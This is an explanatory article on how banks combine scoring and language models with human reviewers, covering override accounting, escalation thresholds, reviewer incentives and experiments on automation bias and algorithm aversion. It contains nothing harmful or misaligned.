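# Human and AI decisions in finance: attention, escalation and override

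## What counts as a combined human and AI decision

Banks, card companies and investment firms make many decisions using both a model and a person. A scoring model estimates the chance that a borrower will default, a fraud model marks a card payment as suspicious, or a language model drafts advice for a client. An employee then accepts the result, changes it or never looks at it. A combined decision system consists of the model, the people who review its output, and the rules for who sees which case and who makes the final decision. Such a system can be more or less accurate than its model, and testing the model alone cannot show which.

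### One application, several outcomes

Suppose a woman asks a bank for a $15,000 loan. The bank uses an application scoring model, which the OCC, a US bank regulator, describes as applying the bank's own definition of good and bad accounts to rank applicants. The model uses her income, debts and repayment history to estimate a 12% chance of default. The bank lends only below 10%, so the recommendation is to refuse. A loan officer opens the file and calls her, and she says her two late payments fell in a gap between jobs. He believes her and approves the loan.

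The model used hard information, meaning facts that a bank can record and check as data. The officer added soft information, meaning impressions and context that are hard to record as data, such as the credibility of a borrower's story. His approval is an override, a person's decision that differs from the model's recommendation.

Another bank could have refused her a loan on the same score from an equally accurate model. One lender might automatically refuse everyone above the cutoff. At another, an officer with forty files to finish might confirm the refusal without making a phone call. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), written for US bank examiners, notes that each bank weighs scores differently and chooses when and where to use them in the lending process.

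AI systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one required 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

### Four arrangements

Some decisions never reach a person. A card issuer can let a model raise or lower customers' credit limits every month based on how they use their accounts, with no employee reading the individual changes. People still shape the results by choosing the model and setting its constraints, but they do this before any customer's case arises.

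In the opening example, the model advises and the officer has the final say, meaning the authority to settle a case after receiving the other party's input. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) illustrates this arrangement with bank lending, where a loan officer or risk manager reviews the recommendation, considers circumstances such as a recent job change, and approves or overrides it. *CredWise* (2026) describes a credit-risk system built for the same arrangement, which separately presents a prediction, passages from the bank's lending policy and an explanation of the score so that the reviewer can inspect the basis of the recommendation. Whether she does so depends on her time and incentives, which software design does not determine.

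A lender with many applications may prefer to let a model decide the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to an underwriter. Escalation means passing a case from the model to a person, or from a junior reviewer to a senior one. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tests language models on this choice, with loan approval among the tasks. In their account, a model should escalate when its estimated chance of being right falls below a set level, the escalation threshold. This depends on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. If a model is wrong but highly confident, no underwriter sees the case.

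Automated trading usually leaves no time for a person to approve each order. Instead, a program places orders all day while a risk officer monitors its positions and can halt it. She is not normally prompted to make a decision, so she has to notice for herself when one is needed.

A bank can use more than one arrangement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching the arrangement to the stakes, with people monitoring routine cases and taking part in individual decisions above a certain value or where the customer is vulnerable. A bank might leave small overdrafts to the model and send every mortgage application to an officer.

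### How review goes wrong

Lenders distinguish overrides by direction. The Open Risk Manual, an online reference on credit risk, calls it a high-side override when a lender refuses an applicant the system would accept, and a low-side override when a lender accepts an applicant the system would refuse. The override rate is the share of recommendations that people change in either direction.

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. An officer follows wrong advice when she confirms a mistaken refusal because the score looks authoritative. Missed problems are harder to catch. A fraud analyst may carefully clear every false alert (a warning about a legitimate transaction) in the day's queue and still never see the stolen card whose payments the model passed as normal. More care with the queue would not have helped her.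 *Automation* reports an experiment in which people faced the same events with and without an automated aid. It traced such omissions to the presence of the aid, although the aid modestly improved performance on the remaining events.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of errors in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. When the AI system flagged every error it could in principle detect and only flagged cases were reviewed, 21 jurisdictions reached the target for payment errors. When the system flagged only 60% of those errors but other cases also received ordinary review, 25 reached it. The detection and correction rates are assumptions, so the counts are weak evidence about any real agency, but the comparison shows why a better detector can't fully replace the review of unflagged cases.

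Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which a person gives a machine's advice less weight than its record warrants. For example, an officer might ignore all of a model's scores because it once rejected a good customer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, classifies failures by their result, as over-reliance when people accept incorrect advice and under-reliance when they reject correct advice. The result alone does not show the person's attitude, because an officer can reject correct advice for a sensible reason that turns out to be false.

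### Bainbridge and the supervisor's job

Concern about people supervising machines goes back at least to the control rooms of the 1970s and 1980s. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants with some examples from flight decks, observed that designers automate what they can and leave operators an arbitrary set of remaining tasks. Operators must take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual, but automation has taken away the daily practice that maintained their skill. They must also watch for rare faults, but Bainbridge cited vigilance research from 1950 which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

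Bainbridge's most serious objection is that if a company installs a computer because human judgement is inadequate for a task, the person who checks the computer has no better standard to check it by. She called this checking "an impossible task".

The argument applies more to some finance jobs than to others. A risk officer overseeing a trading program is much like Bainbridge's operator, with long quiet periods and then only seconds to act. A loan officer is better placed because he can hold a file until tomorrow and can learn things from the applicant that the model never received, which gives him his own basis for judging its output. He loses that basis if he reads only the information the model received.

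### Counting what overrides do

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework by researchers from several disciplines, treats human intervention as a source of risk in its own right, alongside the errors of the AI system. The basic accounting needs a term for each effect:

combined accuracy = model accuracy + share of cases where an override corrects an error − share of cases where an override spoils a right answer

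Suppose a bank uses a model to recommend decisions on 1,000 loan applications. A decision is right if the bank lends to someone who repays or refuses someone who would have defaulted. The model alone gets 900 right. Reviewers A and B each see all 1,000 recommendations and each override 80.

| Who reviews | Overrides | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
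| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Reviewer A | 80 | 50 | 30 | 920 |
| Reviewer B | 80 | 20 | 60 | 860 |
| Overrides at random | 80 | 8 | 72 | 836 |

Both reviewers have an override rate of 8%. A adds 20 right decisions and B destroys 40.

Since each answer is yes or no, every override either corrects a mistake or introduces one, and a reviewer helps only if more than half of her overrides are right. This is hard to achieve when the model is good. The model errs in one case out of ten, so reversing 80 recommendations at random would correct about 8 mistakes and introduce about 72. A quarter of B's overrides are corrections, two and a half times the rate expected by chance, so B has some ability to spot the model's mistakes. But the bank would still be better off without B's overrides, because most of them are wrong.

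A person and a model achieve complementarity when they do better together than either does alone. We can't tell whether A and the model achieve it, because the table doesn't show how many applications A would get right without the model. If she would get 850 right, the pair's 920 is better than either alone, but if she would get 940 right, she does worse with the model than without it.

Supervisors look at override rates because banks can count them immediately. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second Review Process* takes frequent overrides as a sign of a mismatch between the scoring system and the lender's credit policies. A high rate is a reasonable ground for inquiry, but it does not show who or what is at fault. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight and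 asks auditors to read individual cases as well. A low rate is just as ambiguous, because it can result from an excellent model or from a reviewer who accepts every recommendation without checking it.

Researchers can separate some of these possibilities in a laboratory by asking for the person's own answer before showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a scheme that does this, with four outcomes. A person who is right at first either keeps her answer or abandons it after seeing wrong advice, and a person who is wrong at first either keeps hers or abandons it after seeing correct advice. If her first answer matches the advice, the scheme can't show whether she relied on it. Most bank files don't record a first answer. They also lack outcomes for refused applicants, because the bank never learns whether they would have repaid.

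### Why agreement is weak confirmation

An officer's agreement with a bank's model counts as a second opinion in favour of a decision only to the extent that the two draw on separate evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a medical example. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of true cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%. A second flag raises it to 83.1% if the doctor and the system use separate evidence, but leaves it at 6.5% if the second flag repeats the evidence behind the first. Amin and colleagues call the mistake of treating such repetition as corroboration "correlation neglect".

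A loan officer who sees the AI's score first loses independence partly through anchoring, the tendency to start from a given figure and adjust too little. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) includes this effect in a model of joint decisions. In the model, the final judgement shifts toward the AI's recommendation only if the person saw it before forming her own view. Escalation does not remove the problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that on questions where the AI had low confidence, people who saw its outputs adopted incorrect answers more often than not.

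Hiding the score until the officer has written down an opinion would keep the score from anchoring that opinion, but the officer and the model may still rely on the same evidence, such as the credit file. By this reasoning, a phone call to the applicant is worth more than a careful second reading of the file. The overlap in evidence may also grow over time. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) points out that the decisions people make with AI today become training data for later systems, so a future model may learn from officers who had seen its predecessor's scores.

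*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared advice with independent judgement on ten existing datasets, which included skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of false news but no lending. In the independent procedure, a person and an AI system judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. People whose first view conflicted with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas independent tiebreakers agreed with the AI in 71% of such cases. Advised people did better when the AI was wrong, rejecting its answer 80% of the time, compared with 47% for tiebreakers. The independent procedure was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. It required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so a bank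 would have to weigh the extra labour against the gain in accuracy.

### Two kinds of error

Lending decisions can be wrong in two ways, which have been counted together so far. A bad approval is a loan granted to a borrower who then defaults, and a wrongful rejection is a loan refused to an applicant who would have repaid. A low-side override can remove a wrongful rejection or create a bad approval. A high-side override can remove a bad approval or create a wrongful rejection.

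The 10% cutoff in the opening example makes sense for a bank that loses about nine times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. If the bank lent to 100 applicants with a 12% chance of default, it would earn 88 units from the 88 who repaid and lose 108 on the 12 who defaulted, so it refuses them all. Judged on accuracy alone, most of those refusals are errors, and an officer who approved every such applicant would seem to have excellent judgement while losing the bank money.

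The same can happen to Reviewer A. Suppose that the model's 100 errors are 40 bad approvals and 60 wrongful rejections, and that A only overrides rejections. Her 50 corrections cut the wrongful rejections to 10, and her 30 mistakes raise the bad approvals to 70. The number of correct decisions rises from 900 to 920, but if a bad approval costs nine units and a wrongful rejection costs one, the total cost of errors also rises, from 420 units to 640. Her overrides benefit the 50 applicants who received and repaid a loan, at the expense of the bank's shareholders.

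Berger and colleagues found a similar unevenness: independent judgement improved the detection of true positives in all ten datasets, but of true negatives in only half. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) proposes advice that accounts for this difference. The rule is based on how often people err without help in a given type of case, and it recommends the opposite action only when the probability of a mistake passes a threshold that depends on the relative cost of the two errors. Somebody must still set those costs, and a bank that counts only its own losses will set them differently from a regulator who also counts the harm to borrowers refused without good reason.

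## What theory predicts about escalation, review effort and combined accuracy

When a model's prediction about a loan is uncertain, a bank has to decide whether to have an underwriter review the loan. The simplest theory compares the cost of the review with the expected cost of an error by the model, and assumes that the underwriter is always right. Economists and management researchers have since worked out what happens when she misuses the model's output, has little reason to look closely, or cannot find out whether she or the model decides better.

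### The escalation rule

Suppose a wrong decision on a loan costs a bank $2,000 and an underwriter's review costs $50. If the model acts alone and has a probability p of being right, the expected cost is (1 − p) × $2,000. If it escalates, the cost is $50 whatever p is. So the model should escalate when

(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of a review

which rearranges to

p < 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

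Here the threshold is 1 − 50/2,000, or 97.5%. Even a model that is 95% likely to be right should send the case for review, because acting would cost $100 on average, twice the price of a review. At 99%, the model should act, since the average cost falls to $20.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove two theorems about this rule. First, if the model is perfectly calibrated, this threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost, provided some cases lie near it. If the model never reports a figure between 96% and 99%, for example, the bank can move the threshold within that gap without changing its expected cost. Second, if the model's estimates are all too high or too low by the same amount, expected cost rises with the size of the bias.

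A small bias in a model's confidence matters a great deal when the threshold for acting is high. A model that overestimates its chance of being right by two percentage points will act on a case where that chance is really 96%, at an expected cost of $80, when escalating would cost $50. A model that underestimates its chance by two points will escalate a case at 99%, so the bank pays $50 to avoid an expected loss of $20. If it underestimates by 2.5 points, it escalates everything short of certainty. The theorem covers only a uniform bias, but some of the language models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested were overconfident on one task and underconfident on another.

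The rule also assumes that every error costs the same. If a bad approval costs $2,000 and a wrongful rejection costs a ninth of that, about $222, the model needs two thresholds. It should approve an applicant without review only if the chance of default is below 2.5%, and refuse one without review only if that chance is above 77.5%. Everyone in between goes to the underwriter, including the woman in the earlier example with her 12% chance of default. The queue is that long because the calculation assumes a perfect underwriter, but in practice no underwriter can tell for certain who will repay.

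### When the reviewer can be wrong

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju count only the reviewer's labour as a cost of escalation. Reviewer errors are easy to add, though the extension below is simple arithmetic on their rule and not one of their results. If the reviewer is wrong in a share r of the cases she receives, escalation costs $50 + r × $2,000, and the model should escalate when

p < 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error) − r

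A 5% reviewer error rate lowers the threshold from 97.5% to 92.5%. A case at 95% now stays with the model, because acting costs $100 and escalating costs $150.

The threshold should be based on reviewers' error rate on escalated cases, which are usually harder than the rest. Suppose reviewers err on 5% of ordinary cases but 15% of doubtful ones. The right threshold is then 82.5%. A bank that measured the error rate on ordinary cases would set it at 92.5%. It would then escalate cases at 90%, where review costs $350 on average and acting would have cost $200.

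Reviewers may also err more often when the model reports high confidence. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. Suppose reviewers err on 5% of cases when the model's confidence is below 90% and on 10% when it is higher. Escalating a case from the higher-confidence group would then be worthwhile only if the model's chance of being right were below 87.5%. If the model is calibrated, no case in that group meets this condition, so the escalation threshold drops to 90%.

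The same habit does more harm when the model is overconfident. Suppose the model reports 95% confidence in a case but is right only 80% of the time. It acts without escalating, at an expected cost of $400. If a bank rule sends the case to a reviewer anyway, perhaps because the loan is large, the expected cost is $250 when she sees the reported confidence and $150 when the bank hides it. So overconfidence also weakens the review of cases that do reach a person.

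Hiding the AI's prediction matters less if the model's confidence is trustworthy. The best policy that Agarwal and colleagues found was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction. Showing the prediction added a negligible benefit over dividing up the cases alone.

A bank can check the rule against escalated cases whose outcomes it later learns. Escalation is worth its cost only if the reviewers' error rate on those cases is at least 2.5 percentage points lower than the model's would have been. The rule also assumes that each review costs the same. If reviewers make more mistakes on days with long queues, no fixed threshold is right, because the cost of escalating a case depends on how many others are waiting.

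### Counting the same evidence twice

Reviewers can make mistakes because of the model's advice, even when they are careful. The Bayesian framework of Amin and colleagues splits the effect of advice into two parts:

benefit of advice = value of the new information in it − cost of using it badly

Advice can't leave a perfectly rational officer worse off, since she can always ignore it, but it leaves a real officer worse off whenever the second term is larger than the first.

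To work out when this happens, Amin and colleagues treat the evidence about a case as a pool of equally informative clues. The officer and the model each have some of these clues, and the overlap is the share of the model's clues that the officer already has. She knows how reliable the model is, but because of correlation neglect she counts every shared clue twice.

Suppose an officer estimating the loss on a loan has 12 clues about the borrower, and her general knowledge of borrowers is worth another 12. She already has two-thirds of the model's clues. The table uses Amin and colleagues' formulas to show the average squared error of the estimate, multiplied by 1,000, for three models of increasing strength.

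| Model's clues (shared with officer) | Officer alone | Model alone | Both, shared clues counted twice | Both, weighed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (4) | 41.7 | 55.6 | 42.2 | 40.2 |
| 12 (8) | 41.7 | 41.7 | 40.1 | 37.9 |
| 15 (10) | 41.7 | 37.0 | 38.8 | 36.0 |

The weakest model uses two clues that the officer lacks, but its advice makes her slightly less accurate because she gives too much weight to the four clues they share. The middle model helps her, and together they are more accurate than either alone. The strongest model also helps her, but the bank would do better using the model's estimate alone.

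The pattern depends on the overlap. If the officer already has less than half of the model's clues, advice from even a weak model helps. Above half, the model has to reach a minimum strength before it helps at all:

minimum strength = (2 × overlap − 1) × (officer's clues + general knowledge)

With an overlap of two-thirds, this comes to 8 clues. If the overlap is above a second cutoff, which is 75% with these numbers, the pair is never the best choice. The officer should then decide alone unless the model has more clues than she does, in which case the model should decide alone.

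In this framework, a good enough model is more accurate alone than paired with an officer, at any overlap, provided that officers never learn to discount what they already know. This happens only because officers double count evidence. An officer who weighed the evidence correctly would always improve on the model's accuracy, as the last column shows.

Improving the model does not by itself reduce the overlap. Amin and colleagues show that a model drawing more clues from the same pool of records picks up familiar and unfamiliar ones in roughly constant proportions. The overlap changes when the model gets a new source of data, or when the officer spends her time on phone calls instead of the credit file. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, a summary of a discussion between two researchers, reports Alex Moehring's suggestion that a slightly weaker AI can produce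 a better team if it is trained on information that people don't already have.

The result assumes that the officer gives the model's estimate the full weight that independent evidence would deserve. Moehring's study of hundreds of radiologists supports this only in part. The radiologists double counted the clues they shared with the AI, but they also gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement. Agarwal and colleagues found the same underweighting among fact-checkers, mainly because the fact-checkers were overconfident in their own information. An officer who underweights the model counts the shared clues less heavily but also makes too little use of the new ones, so the exact cutoffs are unlikely to hold in a bank.

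The prediction of harm is easier to test. A bank could build a weak score from the credit file and show it to a random half of the officers who have already read that file. If their estimates are no worse than those of the other half, they are discounting the shared evidence, and the central assumption is wrong for that bank.

### Paying someone to look

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School studied reviewers who may skip inspection because it takes effort that their employer can't see. The employer has to pay more for real inspection as the AI becomes more reliable, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

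A simple version shows how this works. A reviewer can inspect a file properly, which costs her $5 worth of effort and catches any mistake, or she can accept the model's answer unread. The bank sees only whether the final decision was right and pays a bonus if it was. If she accepts everything, she still earns the bonus whenever the model is right. Inspection gains her the bonus only in the cases where the model is wrong, so she inspects only if

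bonus × model's error rate ≥ $5

The table compares the bonus this requires with what inspection is worth to the bank when an error costs $2,000.

| Model's error rate | Loss avoided per file | Bonus needed per file |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200 | $50 |
| 5% | $100 | $100 |
| 1% | $20 | $500 |
| 0.1% | $2 | $5,000 |

At a 1% error rate, $5 of effort would save $20, so inspection is worthwhile. But the bank would have to pay $500 to get the reviewer to inspect, almost all of it rewarding the reviewer for the model's correct answers, so the bank does better to let the errors through.

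Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version of Bastani and Cachon's result. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct decisions and the reviewer is risk-neutral, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1 divided by the model's error rate. Payments must also grow without limit as errors disappear under any other scheme that depends on accuracy, including random spot checks, rewards for agreement between reviewers and prizes for a high overall score. In this general case, however, the minimum payment for a risk-neutral reviewer grows much more slowly. The growth is logarithmic, so cutting the error rate from 10% to 0.1% multiplies the minimum by three, compared with a hundred under linear pay.

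Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, lists three things a rational firm might do instead: delay adopting the better AI, accept occasional failures without review, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The firm also does better with an AI whose weaknesses are predictable. Suppose the model errs on 1% of files, all from self-employed applicants, who make up a tenth of the files. The error rate in that group is then 10%, so a $50 bonus is enough to get those files inspected. The other files need no inspection, and the average bonus across all files falls from $500 to $5.

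Yin and colleagues propose that the bank plant wrong answers in a small share of the files a reviewer sees and pay her for each one she catches. If it plants errors in 2% of files and pays $250 per catch, she earns an average of $5 a file by inspecting everything. This just covers her effort, and the amount does not change when the model improves. Since she can't tell which files contain planted errors, she catches the model's real mistakes as well. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and past mistakes that people corrected are a good source. The bank would also have to stop the planted decisions from reaching customers.

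In simulations with survey and protein data, the scheme cost about 70% to 80% less than the alternatives for the same statistical precision. The simulated reviewers responded to pay exactly as the theory assumes, so the results are weak evidence of how much the scheme would save with real employees.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which people exert less effort as the AI improves, so a better algorithm can lead to worse combined decisions. The paper tests the model with 181 professional recruiters. Work by the economist Susan Athey and co-authors, described in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, suggests that firms could motivate people with authority instead of money. A firm may want to give a person the final say even when the AI decides better, because being in charge motivates her to pay attention.

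Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, apply the idea to investment projects in which people and AI do different tasks. Better AI can raise finance workers' pay because it makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker slacks off, so the firm has to pay more to make effort worthwhile.

These predictions depend on what the employer can observe and how it can penalize the reviewer. Yin and colleagues assume that payments can't fall below zero. If the bank could fine a reviewer for a missed error, it could offset a large bonus with a fine and pay her little more than is needed to compensate her for the effort of inspecting. Banks rarely fine employees, but they can dismiss them, and the fear of losing a job may keep a reviewer attentive when no affordable bonus would. The bank can also observe some of her effort if the software records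 which documents she opened. The theory also assumes that she has no professional pride or concern for the borrower.

A bank could test the prediction by planting a few errors before and after it installs a more accurate model, without announcing the errors or paying reviewers to catch them. If pay stays the same and reviewers know the new model is better, they should catch a smaller share of the errors the second time. If they catch the same share, something other than pay for accuracy is keeping them attentive.

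### What overriding can hide

An attentive officer with a good bonus still needs to know how far to trust the model. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, studied whether a person who supervises a machine can learn this from experience. Their decision-maker faces a series of high-stakes choices, such as whether to perform a biopsy. She tries to make the best choice in each case and updates her opinion of the machine when she sees whether it was right. She sees this only if she acts, because without a biopsy she has no result to compare with the machine's recommendation.

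Lending has the same gap with refused applicants. If the officer refuses someone the model would approve, no loan is made, so nobody learns who was right. The outcome shows who was right only when the officer approves someone the model would refuse. When both approve, it does not show which of them judges better.

Suppose an officer disagrees with the model on 200 applications. He approves 50 that it would have refused, and 46 of those borrowers repay. He refuses 150 that it would have approved, and 144 of those applicants would have repaid. If a repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default costs 9, as before, his approvals earn the bank 10 units and his refusals cost it 90. The model is right in 148 of the 200 disagreements. But the bank's files contain repayment outcomes only for the 50 loans he made, and he was right on 92% of those.

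An officer who took that 92% at face value would be making a mistake. The decision-maker in De Véricourt and Gurkan's model avoids this mistake because she draws correct statistical conclusions from the outcomes she sees. But in some conditions she never settles whether the machine is better, and she keeps overriding it regularly without ever dismissing it completely. In others, she may come to believe that the machine is better when it isn't.

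This makes algorithm aversion harder to diagnose. *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, an account of the research from ESMT Berlin, where both researchers work, points out that a person who systematically overrides an algorithm does not necessarily mistrust machines. Her work may never give her the evidence she needs to judge the algorithm. Training her to trust it would not supply that evidence, and would do harm if the algorithm were worse than she is.

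To learn whether refused applicants would have repaid, some banks could approve a small random sample of them or use credit records to see whether they repaid similar loans elsewhere. If officers who receive this information still waver for years between following and overriding the model, the lack of repayment data on refused applicants does not explain their wavering.

Fraud analysts see more of their mistakes than loan officers do. Customers are likely to complain when an analyst blocks a genuine payment, and victims are likely to report a fraudulent one that got through. If missing outcomes are what prevents learning, fraud analysts should settle on how far to trust their model sooner than loan officers do.

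## Laboratory experiments on accepting and rejecting machine advice

In laboratory experiments, researchers can give people cases with known answers, which a bank's records often lack. They can also randomly assign who receives a machine's advice, so that a difference between the groups can be attributed to the advice. Such experiments have produced both automation bias and algorithm aversion, sometimes in very similar groups of people.

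### Following a faulty aid

In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier and their colleague Mark Burdick ran the founding experiments on automation bias, using simulated flight tasks. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the design. Eighty students each sat at a computer and used a joystick to keep a moving target centred. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. These events occurred 100 times over eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each.

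Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended an action. It failed to announce six events and recommended the wrong action for six others. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate, so anyone who kept checking both could catch every mistake.

| Events | Average right without the aid | Average right with the aid |
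|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 where the aid recommended the wrong action | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

(The 6.0 comes from subtracting the other two rows from the total.)

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed 65% of its wrong recommendations. Of these students, 23% followed all six and only one followed none.

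The aid still raised the total number of right responses. Students gained about 11 on the events it handled correctly and lost about 6 on the twelve it got wrong. This is a net benefit if all errors are equally harmful, but the aid would do net harm if an error on those twelve events were more than 1.8 times as harmful as any other. A bank could easily be in that position, because if criminals learn which payments its fraud model passes as normal, the model's misses will include some of the most expensive frauds.

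The aid handled 88 events correctly by itself, so the students who supervised it added less than one right response in 100. They thought the aid missed more events than it did. On average, they guessed that it had announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

### Adding a second reviewer

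Banks often ask a second employee to approve a large loan or payment. Skitka tested a similar safeguard with another 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The pairs missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong recommendations as the students who worked alone. The second student in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so the result is more relevant to a busy colleague than to a full-time checker.

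In the same experiment, telling students that they must verify every recommendation had no significant effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message. Students whose training described the two kinds of error and how to prevent them followed 2.6 of the 6 wrong recommendations, compared with 3.8 after the ordinary training. But they missed just as many unannounced events, probably because there was no recommendation to remind them of the training.

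Professional experience did not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues asked airline pilots to fly simulated flights and made some of them accountable for their performance. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers had not assigned that feeling at random, so careful pilots may just be more inclined to feel accountable.

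Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulation in which almost all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. Afterwards, the pilots wrote that this warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to remember seeing confirming signs that had not been there. A bank that asks officers to record why they accepted a score should therefore expect some of them to sincerely describe checks they did not make.

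### Abandoning a model after seeing it err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* people rejecting a statistical model that made better estimates than they did. In the first of their five experiments, 361 people estimated how well MBA students had performed relative to their classmates, using eight facts such as test scores and work experience. The model used the same facts to estimate the students' performance.

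The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. Before any money was at stake, one group saw how well the model's estimates did for 15 students, one saw how well their own did, one saw both and one saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's estimates or their own would determine their pay for the next ten students. Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 with the model's estimates and $1.38 with their own.

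People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both the model's results and a person's. The model did better in 83% of cases, but this group was still among the least likely to choose it.

People may have avoided the model in the MBA task because it was not very good. Its estimates were wrong by 23 percentile points on average, so people saw some large mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore used a second task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers, in which the model's average error was about half of people's. Seeing the model perform still made people less likely to choose it. Among those who had seen it outperform the human forecasts, this effect was statistically significant in the larger airline experiment, which had 1,036 participants, but not in the smaller one.

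Seeing the model make mistakes reduced people's confidence in it more than seeing their own mistakes reduced their confidence in themselves. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's results. Average confidence in their own estimates was 2.70 among people who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, a difference that was not statistically significant. After seeing the model perform, people were about equally confident in it and in themselves, and most then bet on their own estimates.

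Participants in these experiments had to either accept the algorithm's forecasts unchanged or reject them. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts slightly. A bank could apply this by letting officers move an estimated default risk up or down by two percentage points. An officer could then lower the estimate for the woman in the earlier example from 12% to the bank's 10% cutoff and approve her, but could not approve an applicant at 30%. The bank would lose some accuracy near the cutoff, but officers would use the model everywhere else.

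### How both tendencies can be true

The students in the cockpit could save effort by following the aid, because checking the gauges meant looking away from the moving target. Choosing the model saved Dietvorst's participants no effort, since they had to make their own estimates either way.

The two groups also got different feedback on the machine's mistakes. Dietvorst's participants saw the true result after every practice estimate. In the cockpit, a gauge that entered the red zone returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody pressed the button, so a student could miss an event without ever knowing. The students had to respond to one event after another while their hands were busy, whereas Dietvorst's participants made a single choice about which forecaster to trust.

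The same loan officer could show both tendencies. At a meeting about whether to adopt a new scoring model, he remembers two bad loans that it recommended and argues against it. On a Friday with forty files to finish, he accepts its recommendation on every one. So a survey that finds widespread distrust of AI among a bank's staff is little evidence that they check its output.

On this account, early mistakes should put people off a machine only if they notice them. An experiment in *Bias in the Loop* is consistent with this. In it, 2,784 online workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The first three figures were all wrong for a random half of the workers and all right for the rest, but this made no difference to how often people accepted the next seven. The paper describes no feedback between figures, so participants could lose faith in the AI only by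 catching its errors themselves. However, the same result would follow if people had firm views about AI that three examples could not change.

### Comparing the pair with its better member

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. The paper tested complementarity directly by making 370 comparisons between the combination and whichever of the two was better alone.

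On average, the combination did worse. Martech Zone, a marketing site, gives the average effect as a Hedges' g of −0.23, although it wrongly describes the combination as worse than either working alone. Hedges' g is a difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores:

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the better one alone) ÷ standard deviation

If the better one alone averages 80 points and the standard deviation is 10, a g of −0.23 means that the combination averages 77.7.

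The average includes both gains from combining people with AI, which tended to occur when people were better than the AI alone, and losses, which tended to occur when the AI was better than people alone. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) cites a task of detecting fake reviews in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, and accuracy fell when people made the final decisions. Clark's explanation is that people who are poor at a task are also poor at supervising an AI that does it. Someone who can't recognise a fake review has little chance of recognising the AI's mistakes about fake reviews.

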